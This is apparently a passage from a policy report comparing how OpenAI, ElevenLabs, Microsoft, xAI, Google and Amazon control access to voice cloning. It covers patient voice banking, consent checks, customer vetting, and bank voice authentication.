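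OpenAI planned to add automatic voice authentication so that people could copy only their own voices. Jeff Harris, who led the product, told O'Brien that this could be "limiting for a patient like Lexi", and that medical providers would therefore need somewhat freer access. The company would then rely on clinicians' judgement in cases where its software was likely to fail.

### How ElevenLabs checks patients

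ElevenLabs has built a larger version of that arrangement, which offers patients free accounts through nonprofit partners. Patients have to pass two separate checks.

To get a free ElevenLabs licence, a person losing their speech picks a partner organisation on the company's website, emails it evidence of their condition, and names a speech pathologist or other health professional, according to the International Alliance of ALS/MND Associations' *How To Apply for the ElevenLabs Impact Program* (2026). The partner, not ElevenLabs, reads the documents and decides within a day or two. The licence lasts five years and can be extended, according to ElevenLabs' *Expanding access*. The company says it aims to give a million people free lifetime access. ElevenLabs' *Impact Program* gives a total of over 7,000 voices so far, for people with ALS, oral cancers, Parkinson's and other conditions.

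For the second check, a patient making a professional clone reads a phrase aloud, and the reading has to resemble the uploaded recordings. Patients who fail, or who no longer speak, can ask for manual verification. TalkLink, a New Zealand provider of communication aids, explains in *How to make an ElevenLabs professional voice clone* (2026) that they upload photo identification, a signed consent form and medical evidence. The Scott-Morgan Foundation's *FAQs* list the same three documents and advise patients to start early, while their voice can still pass the check. Neither guide specifies how long the manual review takes.

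These documents show that the applicant is a real person with a disease that affects speech and has signed a statement, but not that the recordings are of the applicant's voice, since a passport contains no voice sample. Someone with a genuine diagnosis could upload recordings of a neighbour. A clinician or colleague who knew the patient before the illness could close this gap by listening to the recordings and confirming whose voice it is. The two guides don't mention this step, although a doctor's letter could in principle include such a confirmation.

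### When the usual check doesn't fit

A patient whose speech is weakened but not gone may still pass the live check by trying repeatedly. Kristin Neva's husband Todd, who has ALS, had more than four hours of recordings from an audiobook and radio spots. In *An AI voice can improve quality of life for people with ALS*, she reports that the live check was the only snag and that he passed after several attempts. Retries also help impostors. Suppose a patient has a 30% chance of passing each time and an impostor has a 0.45% chance, the rate PatientDesk measured. If attempts were independent, the chances of passing at least once in five attempts would be about 83% and 2.2%. In practice, the same slurred voice would tend to fail for the same reason each time, so many patients would gain less.

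Retries don't help a patient who can't read a sentence aloud but can still understand and agree. Because some people with MND might be unable to sign a form, Cave and Bloch offered to record spoken consent for their interviews instead. A patient who can neither speak nor hold a pen might answer questions by eye movement in front of a clinician. Manual verification that requires a signature could exclude that patient or pressure a relative into signing for them.

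Relatives often supply the recordings. Neva describes another woman whose husband could no longer speak. The couple obtained hours of audio from the company where he had worked as a trainer. To pass verification, they had to submit a doctor's statement that his speech was unintelligible, and she had to prove her identity. These checks identify someone to hold responsible if the recordings are misused, but they are weak evidence that the husband wanted the voice. He clearly did, since he was soon sending messages with it, though a reviewer could not have known that from the paperwork alone.

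Some families avoid the question by using an ordinary account. A writer at City, University of London worked with a man named Adam and his family to build him a phone app, using an ElevenLabs subscription. When Adam taps a common phrase, the app reads it aloud in his voice. The arrangement depended on trust between Adam, his family and the writer.

Children raise a harder problem. Bogan's case comes close, since she was 15 when her voice was recorded, but she was an adult when she agreed to the recording's use. A parent would normally have to consent for a younger child, and the child's own wishes should count too, especially since the child will live with the voice. The voice may also need to change. Bogan told O'Brien she was unsure what would happen as she grew older and her synthetic voice stayed a teenager's. Some children have never spoken and have no voice to copy. RCSLT suggests donated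 voices that suit the user's age and accent, in which case the donor has to consent. The guides from the International Alliance, TalkLink and the Scott-Morgan Foundation set out no procedure for children.

They have none for death either. A dead person can't sign ElevenLabs' form, so a family can't use the manual route, as the guides describe it, to make a new clone. But a voice made during the patient's life can still be used for as long as the account exists. Harris said OpenAI wanted everyone whose voice it used to be "consenting on an ongoing basis", which nobody can do after death. A patient who agreed to a communication aid hasn't obviously agreed to let his widow hear new bedtime stories in his voice, though some patients would be glad to allow it. The simplest solution is to ask patients while they can answer, and store the answer with the voice.

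### Misuse, and a ban that silenced a patient

The clinical studies, guides and news reports on these programmes describe no case in which someone used a patient's banked voice for fraud or impersonation, but this is only weak evidence that no misuse has occurred. Cave and Bloch say there is very limited research on the security of banked voices. Victims of scam calls would rarely learn which service made the voice, and patients who can't speak would find it hard to report a carer who misused their voice. If 10 of ElevenLabs' 7,000 voices had been misused, and each case had a one-in-ten chance of becoming public, there would be about a 35% chance that none had become public.

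Someone other than the patient could misuse the voice, since the patient's device often stays logged in and family members or carers may handle it. To connect an ElevenLabs voice to communication software, a patient following TalkLink's guide creates an access key, a code that lets other software generate speech from the account. Anyone who copied the key could generate speech in the patient's voice. One of Cave and Bloch's interviewees worried about his bank, which recognised customers by voice. He went ahead with voice banking but turned off voice access to his bank account. OpenAI has since called on banks to phase out voice-based authentication.

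In one documented case, however, a control harmed a patient. Joyce Esser, a British woman with a form of MND, typed what she wanted to say into a device, which spoke it in her old voice, according to an extract in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Woman Made Her AI Voice Clone Say 'Arse.'* (2025). She typed sentences containing "arse" and "knickers" for her ElevenLabs voice to say. Vice's *Disabled Woman's AI Voice Clone Was Banned*, drawing on a report in MIT Technology Review, recounts that the company warned her about her language, told her it would dismiss the warning, and banned her the next day. ElevenLabs later restored her account.

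The company banned Esser under a rule about what users may say, treating a patient's conversation as if it were ordinary content. Her identity, consent and medical need were not in doubt. An audiobook producer who loses an account for a week loses some work, but Esser lost the use of her own voice. Software that runs on the user's device avoids this risk because no company can switch the voice off remotely. The Scott-Morgan Foundation recommends that people with ALS make both an ElevenLabs clone and a traditional banked voice, partly because ElevenLabs needs an internet connection.

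### Whether patients needed a restricted product

Voice banking began without restricted-access tools, and most of it still doesn't depend on them. Acapela sells its service for about £90 a year, Personal Voice comes with the phone, and Adam's app used a paid ElevenLabs plan. In the tongue-cancer study, the cloning ran offline on a clinician's workstation. Patients also had another option when the Lifespan pilot began. O'Brien reports that ElevenLabs had tested similar technology with people who had lost their speech, including a lawyer who uses her clone in court.

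Some patients need an exception, because a strict check on whose voice a customer may copy will turn away people whose voices have changed. A human reviewer can let them through, and the product can still be open to everyone else. ElevenLabs offers manual review alongside its public service and has reached thousands of patients, whereas patients could get Voice Engine only through one of OpenAI's few partners.

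Barry argues that fears of misuse should not obstruct a technology that gives people back their voices. His case for helping patients is hard to dispute, but it doesn't settle whether OpenAI should have released Voice Engine to everyone, because the people at risk from a general release are mostly not patients. OpenAI's caution did patients little harm, largely because other companies were less cautious. If every company had limited cloning to a handful of partners, a patient like Barry would have had only the 50-phrase voice that reproduced his slurred speech. The other companies' tools were also available to anyone who wanted to clone a voice for fraud.

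## OpenAI's Voice Engine: from a withheld model to a product for selected customers

OpenAI first developed Voice Engine in late 2022 and began offering voice cloning to selected customers about three years later. In the meantime, it used the same model in public products, where customers could choose from a few voices but couldn't add new ones.

| Date | What OpenAI offered | Who could use it | Which voices |
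|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Voice mode in ChatGPT | ChatGPT users | Presets, from professional actors |
| November 2023 | Text-to-speech for developers | API customers | Six presets, from professional actors |
| Late 2023 | Private tests of Voice Engine | A few partners | Speakers who had consented |
| December 2025 | Custom voices made from recordings | "Eligible" customers | Speakers who pass a consent check |
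| October 2026 | Custom voices made from a text description | All API customers | Invented voices |

### Preset voices from a cloning model

OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024) explains that the model starts with random noise and removes it step by step until the result resembles how the speaker in a 15-second sample would read the text. As with other zero-shot systems, the same process produces both preset voices and clones, which differ only in who supplies the sample.

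OpenAI created the six voices in its API, the programming interface that developers use, from 15-second samples recorded by professional actors. When OpenAI published this detail in June 2024, it "really surprised" Simon Willison, a developer who had already built a tool on the API (Willison, 2024). By then, developers had been using a cloning system for seven months, though it accepted only OpenAI's own samples.

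Limiting customers to preset voices is a simple control and hard to get around, because a customer who can't supply a recording can't ask for a copy of a neighbour's voice. But it rules out every use that needs a real person's voice. OpenAI applied the same restriction to GPT-4o, a 2024 model that handles speech directly, and announced that its audio would use only preset voices at general release. ChatGPT's voice feature, which has run on GPT-Live since July 2026, also has a fixed set of voices, according to CMOtech.

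### The terms for partners

OpenAI began demonstrating an early version to policymakers in the summer of 2023 and started private tests late that year. Besides the Lifespan doctors, the partners included Age of Learning, which makes educational material for children, and HeyGen, which translated videos into other languages while keeping the speaker's own voice. Dimagi used the model to give community health workers feedback in Swahili and in Sheng, an informal Kenyan mix of languages. Livox used it in a communication app for people who cannot speak.

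On 29 March 2024 OpenAI announced that it would preview Voice Engine but not release it widely, and mentioned the risks of an election year. New Hampshire authorities were then investigating the robocall in President Biden's voice (Associated Press, *OpenAI holds back public release of tech that can clone someone's voice*, 2024).

Like the Lifespan doctors, every partner had to get the speaker's informed consent and could not give individual users tools for making voices. Partners also had to tell listeners that the voice was AI-generated, and they could not impersonate anyone without consent or a legal right. OpenAI watermarked the audio to make it traceable and monitored how partners used the model. The ban on tools for individual users probably did the most to limit access to voice cloning, because without it a single partner could have offered cloning to the public through its own app.

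OpenAI also said that any broad release, by itself or anyone else, should verify that the original speaker is knowingly adding their voice and include a "no-go voice list" that detects and blocks voices too similar to those of prominent people. It said it would decide whether to release Voice Engine after the tests and a public debate, and did not promise a release even if it could meet both conditions.

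### The product for eligible customers

OpenAI gave the decision little publicity. Neowin reported that when OpenAI released new audio models in March 2025, it said it was exploring ways for developers to bring their own voices. OpenAI's *Changelog* dates the launch of custom voices to 15 December 2025, in one sentence at the end of an entry about four updated audio models. The custom voices run on these newer models, and OpenAI no longer uses the name Voice Engine for them.

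A week later, *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025) mentioned "broader access" to custom voices, which suggests that some customers already had access. Salama proposed using the voices for customer support and brand avatars, whereas OpenAI's 2024 examples were mostly about health and education. Salama did not report what OpenAI learned from the partner tests.

Salama says OpenAI limits the product to eligible customers "to ensure safe use", but gives no criteria. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) still told customers to ask the sales team about eligibility. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much OpenAI selects customers for safety rather than contract size, and a small charity that is refused doesn't know what it would have to change to qualify.

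According to OpenAI's guide as of October 2026, an eligible customer uploads two recordings. In the first, the speaker reads OpenAI's fixed consent phrase, which is available in 16 languages. The second is a sample of the voice to copy and can last up to 60 seconds. OpenAI rejects the sample if the speaker doesn't match the one in the consent recording. Each organisation can create at most 20 voices this way.

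The 20-voice limit has much the same effect as the old ban on tools for individuals, since no company could run a public cloning app with only 20 voices. It would also stop a hospital from serving more than 20 patients through one account, unless OpenAI made an exception.

### Whether OpenAI met its own conditions

OpenAI has largely met the condition about verifying speakers, since the sample has to match the consent recording. But the consent sentence is always the same and the customer uploads the recording as a file, so an impostor could use another company's tool to generate the sentence in the target's voice. That recording would then match a genuine sample of the target. The guide mentions no test for synthetic speech and gives no error rates. OpenAI's vetting reduces this risk, because an impostor would first have to become an eligible customer.

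The word "knowingly" is harder to satisfy, because the sentence names neither the customer nor the purpose.

It is unclear whether OpenAI has met the condition about prominent people. The guide doesn't mention a list of blocked voices, though OpenAI may have one. Such a list would be most useful against forged consent recordings, which are easiest to make for politicians and celebrities because they have the most speech online.

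OpenAI set its conditions for a broad release, and it still sells voice cloning only to customers it selects, so it hasn't broken its word. Opening the product to everyone would test whether it keeps to those conditions.

### Voices made from a description

OpenAI did open a related product to all API customers. Since 16 October 2026, they have been able to type a description, such as a calm adult voice with an American accent and a medium pitch, and receive a new synthetic voice. The customer supplies no recording, so there is no speaker to ask for consent. Creating a voice is free, and each organisation can make up to 100. The voices work only with GPT-Live.

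This takes some pressure off the cloning product, which OpenAI can keep for customers who need a particular person's voice.

A customer can still write a description meant to imitate a real person. OpenAI tells customers not to request an imitation of a named person, a public figure or a fictional character, and doesn't allow children's voices. Its *Service terms*, updated in November 2026, forbid using the feature to reproduce anyone's voice without express consent. Software could catch a request that contains a celebrity's name, although the guide doesn't mention such a filter. It would be much harder to catch a customer who leaves out the name and describes the celebrity's accent, age, pitch, hoarseness and pace. The guide advises customers to change one quality at a time and compare the results, which is sensible for designing a brand voice but would also help someone imitate a famous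 voice more closely.

It isn't known how close a customer could get. As a rough illustration, PatientDesk's voice comparison wrongly matched 0.45% of pairs of different speakers. If each of 100 invented voices independently had that chance of passing for one particular person, the probability that at least one would pass would be 1 − 0.9955¹⁰⁰, or about 36%. A voice that passes a software threshold may not fool the person's family, and invented voices may resemble one another too much to count as 100 separate attempts. But if the customer describes the target, the invented voices start closer to the target's voice than a random stranger's would.

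A fraudster who wants to imitate someone's daughter will do better with a tool that copies her voice from a voice message than with one that creates a voice from a description. Performers with distinctive voices are the most exposed to description-based imitation, because an advertiser might prefer to approximate their voices rather than pay them. OpenAI warns customers that the voices they create may not be unique, and it excludes the feature from its promise to cover customers' costs in certain legal claims. An advertiser that creates a soundalike therefore carries more of the legal risk, which may discourage some.

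OpenAI also leaves it to customers to tell listeners that the speech is AI-generated. Since 2 November 2026, every organisation has been able to use GPT-Live to make outgoing phone calls, where disclosure matters most. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) reports one technical safeguard, a hidden watermark called SynthID that supported GPT-Live audio has carried since 31 July. Anyone can check a file for it with a public tool. The watermark may help investigators after a call, but the person who answers the phone has no file to check.

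### Did banks stop trusting voices?

When OpenAI withheld Voice Engine, it asked institutions to phase out voice-based authentication for bank accounts and other sensitive information, governments to explore protections for people's voices, and the public to learn about deceptive AI content. It also called for better ways to trace where recordings come from.

Banks had a reason to keep voice authentication. HSBC UK (2021) said its Voice ID system had more than 2.8 million active customers and had prevented almost £249 million of telephone fraud in a year. Those are the bank's own figures from before cheap voice cloning, but they show what a bank would think it was losing by dropping the system. The alternative, security questions, is also vulnerable because criminals can steal or guess the answers.

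In October 2024 New York's financial regulator advised firms to consider avoiding voice, video and text messages when confirming identity. Debevoise's *Managing Cybersecurity Risks Arising from AI* (2024) lists the alternatives the regulator recommended, including digital certificates, which a deepfake cannot imitate. Mayer Brown's *New York State Department of Financial Services Issues Industry Letter* (2024) notes that the guidance imposed no new requirements. In July 2025 NIST issued a rule against using voice comparison to log in to online services.

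That same month, 16 months after OpenAI's request, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Federal Reserve conference that some financial institutions still accepted a voiceprint as authentication. "AI has fully defeated that," he said (Fortune, 2025). The trade publication Biometric Update was sceptical of the warning because Altman was also selling AI, but this conflict of interest doesn't make the warning wrong.

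Some large suppliers have left the voice biometrics market. *AWS & Google Have Left the Voice Biometrics Market, Microsoft Is Retreating* (Mitchell, 2025) reports that Amazon announced the end of its Voice ID service in May 2025 and that Google removed its equivalent from its website two months later. Fear of cloning may not have been the cause. In Biometric Update's *Amazon to end support for voice biometrics, recommends Pindrop*, the consultant Simon Marchand blames Amazon's poor grasp of the technology and insufficient investment. Amazon also referred its customers to another voice-security company, so its exit didn't necessarily lead banks to stop identifying customers by voice. An undated article by KQED, a Californian broadcaster, describes a growing number of financial institutions encouraging customers to sign up for voice identification.

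European regulation may not close the gap. *New anti-deepfake rules ignore a key risk AI creates for banks* (Jakimenko, 2026) argues that the EU's AI Act lacks rules on identity verification where they are needed. Removing voiceprints would also not stop other kinds of impersonation. *Italian bank loses $108M to AI messaging fraud* (McConvey, 2026) reports that fraudsters used AI impersonation to steal €95 million from the Italian bank Fideuram, and nothing suggests that they defeated a voice login.

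OpenAI's request had therefore been only partly met when it began selling custom voices in December 2025, five months after Altman's speech. OpenAI didn't say that society was now ready. It may have concluded that this product would add little to the danger because of the consent check and the selection of customers. That is plausible, but it is a different argument from giving society time to prepare.

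### Did the delay help?

The case for the delay is that OpenAI kept an easy and possibly cheap cloning tool off the market during the 2024 elections, and used the announcement to warn people about the technology. SiliconANGLE (2024) cites a TechCrunch report that Voice Engine was priced well below ElevenLabs. A cheaper tool from the maker of ChatGPT might have reached people who would never have looked for a specialist service.

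The case against withholding the model is that anyone determined to clone a voice could already do so. The Associated Press reported at the time of the announcement that start-ups were selling voice cloning, in some cases to the public. ElevenLabs had recently raised $80 million and claimed users at more than 40% of Fortune 500 companies. The Biden robocall had gone out two months before the announcement, while only OpenAI's partners could use its model. Altman conceded the general point in 2025. *AI's voice mimicking software is so powerful that Sam Altman is terrified* (Lichtenberg, 2025) quotes him as saying that OpenAI's decision not to release the technology "does not mean it does not exist".

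OpenAI could have released the model in 2024 with the consent check it uses now, instead of withholding it. Suppose 1,000 people would have tried to misuse that product and the check would have stopped 800 of them. If 90% of the other 200 would have switched to a rival, withholding the model prevented misuse by 20 people. If only half would have switched, it prevented misuse by 100. These numbers are invented, and nobody has published an estimate of the real ones, but the benefit of withholding the model shrinks quickly as the check improves or rivals' tools become easier to find.

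There is little evidence that OpenAI set a norm. Google now requires a consent sentence nearly identical to OpenAI's, which may be imitation or may be the obvious wording. Meta's Audiobox demo required a live spoken prompt in 2023, before OpenAI published its conditions. Companies already selling voice cloning to the public did not withdraw it in response to OpenAI's decision to hold back.

The delay also hurt legitimate users other than patients. A school outside the small group of partners had to go to a company with looser rules or do without. OpenAI had commercial reasons for moving slowly, too. It had applied to trademark the name ten days before the announcement, and the preview let it advertise the model while still working out what to sell.

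The delay probably prevented a small amount of misuse and did little to prepare banks. OpenAI could make this judgement less speculative by publishing what its monitoring of the partners found, how many applicants it has turned away since 2025, and how often its consent check has rejected a mismatched voice.

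## Microsoft's approved-customer scheme and other business-only tiers

Microsoft began selecting customers for voice cloning almost five years before OpenAI launched custom voices for "eligible" customers, and it has published much more than OpenAI about how it selects them. Microsoft's Custom Neural Voice became "generally available" in February 2021, after a preview that began in September 2019. Microsoft's *Are you talking to me?* explained that this meant the technology was ready for production, not that the public could use it. Wright (2021) reported in *Digital speech gets neural overhaul* that companies still had to submit a form and be approved. Early users included AT&T, Duolingo and the insurer Progressive.

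### Applying for access

Microsoft calls the scheme Limited Access, and has since extended it to custom avatars and facial recognition. Applicants fill in a separate form for each service and must use a company email address, because Microsoft denies applications from personal ones. They must also be "managed customers", meaning they already work with a Microsoft account team. Other organisations can submit the form and wait to hear of any opportunities, but they can't ask to become managed customers. Microsoft normally replies within 5 to 10 business days.

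Applicants choose a use from a fixed list on the form. For custom voices, Microsoft permits nine broad uses, including teaching, entertainment, marketing, telephone menus, public announcements and communication aids for people with speech impairments. Many of these specify a fictional brand or character voice, although writers may also have their own work read in their own voice. The public announcements category excludes news. Microsoft prohibits all other uses, and a customer whose use isn't on the list can only suggest it through a feedback form.

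The contract requires an approved customer to get the voice actor's consent and to make clear to listeners that the voice is synthetic. The customer then submits a recording in which the actor gives their own name and the company's. Microsoft requires the names the customer enters to match the spoken ones, and software compares the voice with the training audio. The statement is weaker than OpenAI's or Google's in one respect, because the speaker says they are "aware" that the company will use the recordings to create a synthetic voice but doesn't say they agree.

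Under Limited Access, Microsoft therefore asks who the customer is, whose voice will be copied and what the copy is for. The customer in the earlier example, who tricked an actor into voicing a fake bank helpline, would also need a relationship with a Microsoft account team. The declared use is the hardest to verify because Microsoft approves it before the customer has generated anything.

Because Microsoft hosts the technology, it can also change the terms for customers it has already admitted. In June 2022 it gave existing custom-voice customers about a year to register again and get approval for a listed use, or lose access.

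### The ban on politicians' voices

The 2021 code of conduct prohibited customers from simulating the voices of politicians or government officials, "even with their consent", according to Wright. By 2024, Microsoft's *Code of conduct for Azure AI Speech text to speech* also prohibited simulating their images. A unified code for all of Microsoft's AI services for businesses has since replaced it, and the April 2025 version kept the ban.

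A politician's consent doesn't protect voters, because they would have less reason to suspect a forged clone if politicians regularly used authorised ones. A complete ban is also easier to apply than a rule requiring reviewers to judge each campaign's plans. But the code makes no medical exception, so a mayor with ALS could not use a communication aid built on Microsoft's cloning, even though such aids are on the permitted list.

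Other rules became looser in the unified 2025 code, which Microsoft describes as different in "structure and phrasing". The 2024 speech code banned unsolicited phone calls, but the new code mentions them only as a means of harmful deception or manipulation. Customers who let outside users clone their voices previously had to use technical measures to ensure that the clones served only approved purposes. They now need controls that "reduce the likelihood of misuse". The older code said that customers who broke the terms of service "will lose access", while the new one says that they "may", at Microsoft's discretion.

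### From 2,000 phrases to a few seconds

Microsoft's technology gave Bugs Bunny a synthetic voice for an AT&T shop in Dallas. An approved voice actor recorded about 2,000 phrases and lines in a studio, which nobody could have obtained without the actor's cooperation. Microsoft says a full custom voice still requires at least 300 recorded utterances. It lets anyone try a "lite" version for demonstration by recording 20 to 50 scripted sentences, but business use requires approval.

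Liao (2023), in *Azure AI Speech launches Personal Voice in preview*, announced a product that needed only a 60-second sample, so having a sample no longer suggested that the speaker had taken part. Microsoft still required the recorded statement and permitted only two uses. Customers could build the voice into an application that read only text they controlled and did not let users share the audio, or they could dub entertainment while keeping sole control of the voice. The restriction on text would make a clone nearly useless for scam calls, even if it was made without the speaker's consent.

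Microsoft later extended the approved uses to business content, such as marketing and internal communications, and to video translation. It doesn't require a separate audio consent for translated videos, which is convenient when a film has dozens of speakers. The code of conduct still obliges the customer to obtain any consent the law requires, but Microsoft has only the customer's word that the speakers agreed.

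The amount of audio needed to clone a voice has continued to shrink. In April 2026, Microsoft offered cloning from 10 seconds of audio with a newer model, MAI-Voice-1, again subject to approval. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Voice-2* (2026) recommends 5 to 60 seconds for the successor model. In the company's listening tests across 11 languages, 45.5% of listeners preferred the synthetic speech and 44% preferred human recordings.

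Microsoft AI also claims that "No unlicensed voice cloning is possible" with MAI-Voice-2. Its *MAI-Voice-2 Model Card* (2026) describes the same safeguards as before, an access review followed by a consent recording. As with OpenAI's check, a dishonest customer who passed the review could forge that recording with another company's cloning tool.

Microsoft's code requires more evidence that the speaker is present when customers offer voice cloning to their own users. The application must show a new script for each recording session and block existing recordings, and users may clone only their own voices. The extra evidence makes sense because Microsoft hasn't vetted these users.

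Microsoft also restricts access to two types of custom avatar, one requiring at least 10 minutes of video and the other a single image. Microsoft's *Equip voice agents with custom voice* (2026) applies the voice approval process to call-centre software too.

### xAI's free console and enterprise interface

xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, lets members of the public clone a voice without declaring a use for approval. In the launch announcement for xAI's *Custom Voices*, the company describes two checks in its console, the website where customers manage their accounts. The speaker reads a passphrase aloud, and a speech recogniser checks the words in real time. Software then compares speaker embeddings from the passphrase and the longer recording.

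By xAI's account, the console therefore does verify the speaker. The company also says that users can't clone an existing recording or another person's voice. But in *Clone your voice*, xAI invites users to "upload a short recording" or make one in the browser, which suggests that an existing recording can work if its speaker is available to read the passphrase. The claim about other people's voices holds only if the check never accepts the wrong speaker or a synthetic passphrase, and xAI gives no error rates.

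One passphrase on the product page is six unrelated words, beginning with "lantern" and "river". If the words change each time, the passphrase is good evidence that the speaker is present, like Alania-2's random sentence. xAI also treats it as evidence of consent, although the words don't mention voice cloning.

xAI also lets businesses create voices through its API, but only if they are enterprise customers, according to the developer documentation for *Custom Voices*, updated on 15 October 2026. They only have to send an audio file, and the documentation lists no field for a passphrase or consent recording. They can label the intended use, such as "narration" or "advertisement", but the label is optional and xAI doesn't describe any review of it. The launch announcement says every custom voice goes through both checks, so xAI may verify enterprise speakers in some other way. If it doesn't,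 it is relying on its knowledge of the customer and checking the speaker only when a member of the public creates a voice.

Each team can create 30 voices free in the console and ask for more. The product is available only in the United States, except Illinois.

### Does privacy law explain the Illinois exclusion?

xAI gives no reason for excluding Illinois. Documentation archived by Tech Dev Notes (2026) shows that the restriction was already in place on 28 June 2026. The most likely explanation is the state's Biometric Information Privacy Act. A complaint against Microsoft, Loevy & Loevy's *Microsoft BIPA Complaint* (2026), sets out the relevant duties. Before a company collects a voiceprint, it has to give written notice of the purpose and duration and obtain a written release. The speaker embeddings that xAI uses to match a passphrase could count as voiceprints.

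The act has led to thousands of lawsuits, according to Capitol News Illinois, which reported nine new class actions in May 2026 against companies including Google, Amazon, Apple and Microsoft over voices used to train AI. *The Voiceprint You Didn't Mean to Create*, by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, discusses *Delgado v. Meta*, in which a federal court refused to rule for Meta before trial. The firm concludes that companies risk being sued over voice data that could identify people, even if they never use it that way.

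The law doesn't forbid voice cloning, however. xAI could ask for a written release from someone who is already using its console, so the exclusion looks like a decision to avoid legal risk. The act also discourages companies from checking that the speaker is the person whose voice is being cloned, because the check requires processing the kind of data that exposes them to lawsuits. If xAI applies the exclusion by customer location, it doesn't protect people in Illinois from customers in other states who have recordings of them.

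### Google and Amazon

For an earlier custom voice product, Google Cloud reviewed each proposed use and required a recording of a sentence that Google chose. Its newer cloning product needs only about 10 seconds of speech, and Google Cloud's *Voice cloning* still describes access as restricted. Customers can't replace the standard consent sentence. Each project can clone up to 10 voices per minute, in theory 14,400 a day, with no limit on the total. Without a cap like OpenAI's, Google depends more on choosing its customers well.

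Amazon sells custom voices as individual projects. AWS's *Amazon Polly* gives no eligibility criteria and tells interested companies to contact an account manager or the sales team to discuss their goals.

| Product | Who may use it | Whose voice | What for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Personal Voice | Managed customers, after review | Recorded statement naming speaker and company, matched to the sample | Listed uses only |
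| Google instant cloning | Customers granted access | Fixed consent sentence | No list in the cloning guide |
| Amazon Brand Voice | Customers who go through sales | No check described | Discussed for each project |
| xAI console | US users outside Illinois | Live passphrase, matched to the sample | No approval described |
| xAI API | Enterprise customers in the same area | No check described | Optional label |

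### Unpublished outcomes

Microsoft, Google, Amazon and xAI describe their rules but don't say how many customers they have approved, refused or removed. Microsoft hasn't said how many existing customers lost access after the 2023 deadline. The companies' documents and the press reports on these products describe no case of fraud or impersonation using a clone made by an approved customer.

A clean public record could mean that reviewers turned fraudsters away, that few fraudsters applied because easier tools were available, or that misuse happened and nobody traced it. AT&T and Duolingo were unlikely to run scam calls even without a review, so a lack of scandals among customers like these doesn't show that the review achieved anything.

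Personal Voice audio is especially difficult to trace. Microsoft adds a watermark that identifies the voice used, but only eligible customers can get the detection tool. Someone who receives a suspicious call would have to record it and persuade Microsoft or one of those customers to test it. OpenAI's watermark checker, by contrast, is public.

The most informative figure might be the number of approved customers whose consent recordings failed to match their training audio. Frequent deliberate mismatches would show that vetting organisations isn't enough to prevent unauthorised cloning. If there were almost none, the speaker check might be adding little, or it might be deterring customers who know about it. Microsoft would need to separate deliberate mismatches from poor recordings, but it could investigate because it knows who the customers are.

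### The cost to everyone else

Microsoft offers more than 400 prebuilt voices without registration, so the managed-customer rule mainly harms small organisations that need a particular person's voice. A freelance audiobook producer may have a signed contract and a narrator willing to read any consent statement Microsoft requires, but still can't use the service.

The rule is defensible because an account team knows who the customer is, and an established company has a contract and a reputation to lose. Checking thousands of unknown applicants would also cost money. But Microsoft assigns account teams for commercial reasons, so having one only roughly indicates that a customer is trustworthy.

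Applicants may not realise that they are ineligible. In *Custom Avatar*, a post on Microsoft's support forum, Amrutha M (2026) reported applying for a custom avatar and getting no response. A moderator replied that approval usually took one or two weeks, sometimes longer. More than two weeks later, another moderator explained that only managed customers could use the feature and suggested contacting sales.

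Research isn't among the permitted uses for custom voices. The code of conduct allows customers to generate otherwise forbidden material to test safety systems, but this doesn't give outsiders access to the cloning service. A university group that wants to test whether Microsoft's cloned voices can pass a bank's voice check would have to use the lite version or find a sponsor inside the scheme.

Patients are also at a disadvantage. Microsoft permits custom voices for people with speech impairments, but a patient can't apply from a personal email address and would have to go through a hospital, charity or manufacturer that is already a managed customer. xAI advertises its console for people who have lost the ability to speak, yet its passphrase check requires speech. A patient who can no longer read aloud would therefore need an organisation to apply to Microsoft on their behalf, or a service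 with manual verification, such as ElevenLabs.

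## ElevenLabs and other low-cost cloning services: controls added after misuse

ElevenLabs opened voice cloning to the public and added controls after people misused it, whereas Microsoft and OpenAI selected their customers before letting them clone a voice. The table lists the main steps and the question each one is meant to answer.

| Date | Step at ElevenLabs | Question it asks |
|---|---|---|
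| 23 January 2023 | Public test version, with free cloning | None |
| 1 February 2023 | Company announces that only paying users may clone voices | Who the user is |
| June 2023 | Public tool for recognising ElevenLabs audio | None in advance, but it helps tracing |
| February 2024 | Blocked-voice list | Whose voice it is |
| By November 2024 | Ban on political campaigning, with software to detect political content | What the copy is for |
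| By March 2025 | Speaker verification for high-fidelity clones | Whose voice it is |

### The open launch

ElevenLabs released the test version on the day it announced $2 million in funding, according to Harrison Dupré's *Series of Un4Chanate Events*. A new user could upload about a minute of clean speech and type text for a copy of that voice to read. Within a week, users of the anonymous message board 4chan were posting clips in celebrities' voices. Joseph Cox, a reporter at Vice's technology site Motherboard, found one in which a voice like the actor Emma Watson's read from *Mein Kampf*. A post that collected many of the clips included a link to ElevenLabs, which suggested that its software had made them. The Verge's *4chan users embrace AI voice clone tool to generate celebrity hatespeech* (2023) describes a test, a year before the robocall, in which its reporters made a copy of President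 Biden's voice announce an invasion of Russia.

On 30 January ElevenLabs acknowledged the misuse and asked the public for suggestions. International Business Times quotes three ideas from the company. ElevenLabs could ask for payment details or even full identification, which would help establish who the user was. It could require a sample of the voice reading a prompted text, as evidence that the speaker had taken part. Or it could end self-service cloning and have staff review every request, which would also let a reviewer ask what the copy was for.

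ElevenLabs began requiring payment to create new voices, leaving free users with only the ready-made ones. The company blamed the malicious clips on "free anonymous accounts", according to PC Gamer's *AI company promises changes*, and conceded that charging "won't always prevent abuse". It argued that paying would make users less anonymous and force them to think twice. It also promised to release a tool the following week for recognising its own audio, but the tool did not come out until June.

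A card payment is weak evidence of identity because it shows only that someone could use the card. New customers could also start for $1, too little to deter a fraudster hoping to steal thousands of dollars. Requiring payment is more useful against people who want to make an offensive joke for free, and against banned users, who would need another card to return.

ElevenLabs later used the payment and contact details to screen new accounts. *An update on our preparation for elections* explains that these details help the company block accounts linked to fraud or to "high-risk geographies". Blocking by geography also turns away honest people who live there, and a payment requirement shuts out people who have no card.

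### The Biden robocall

Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had worked for Dean Phillips's campaign against Biden for the Democratic nomination. The campaign denied any involvement in what followed. The *Forfeiture Order* (2024) from the FCC, the US communications regulator, reconstructs the events from emails, text messages and interviews.

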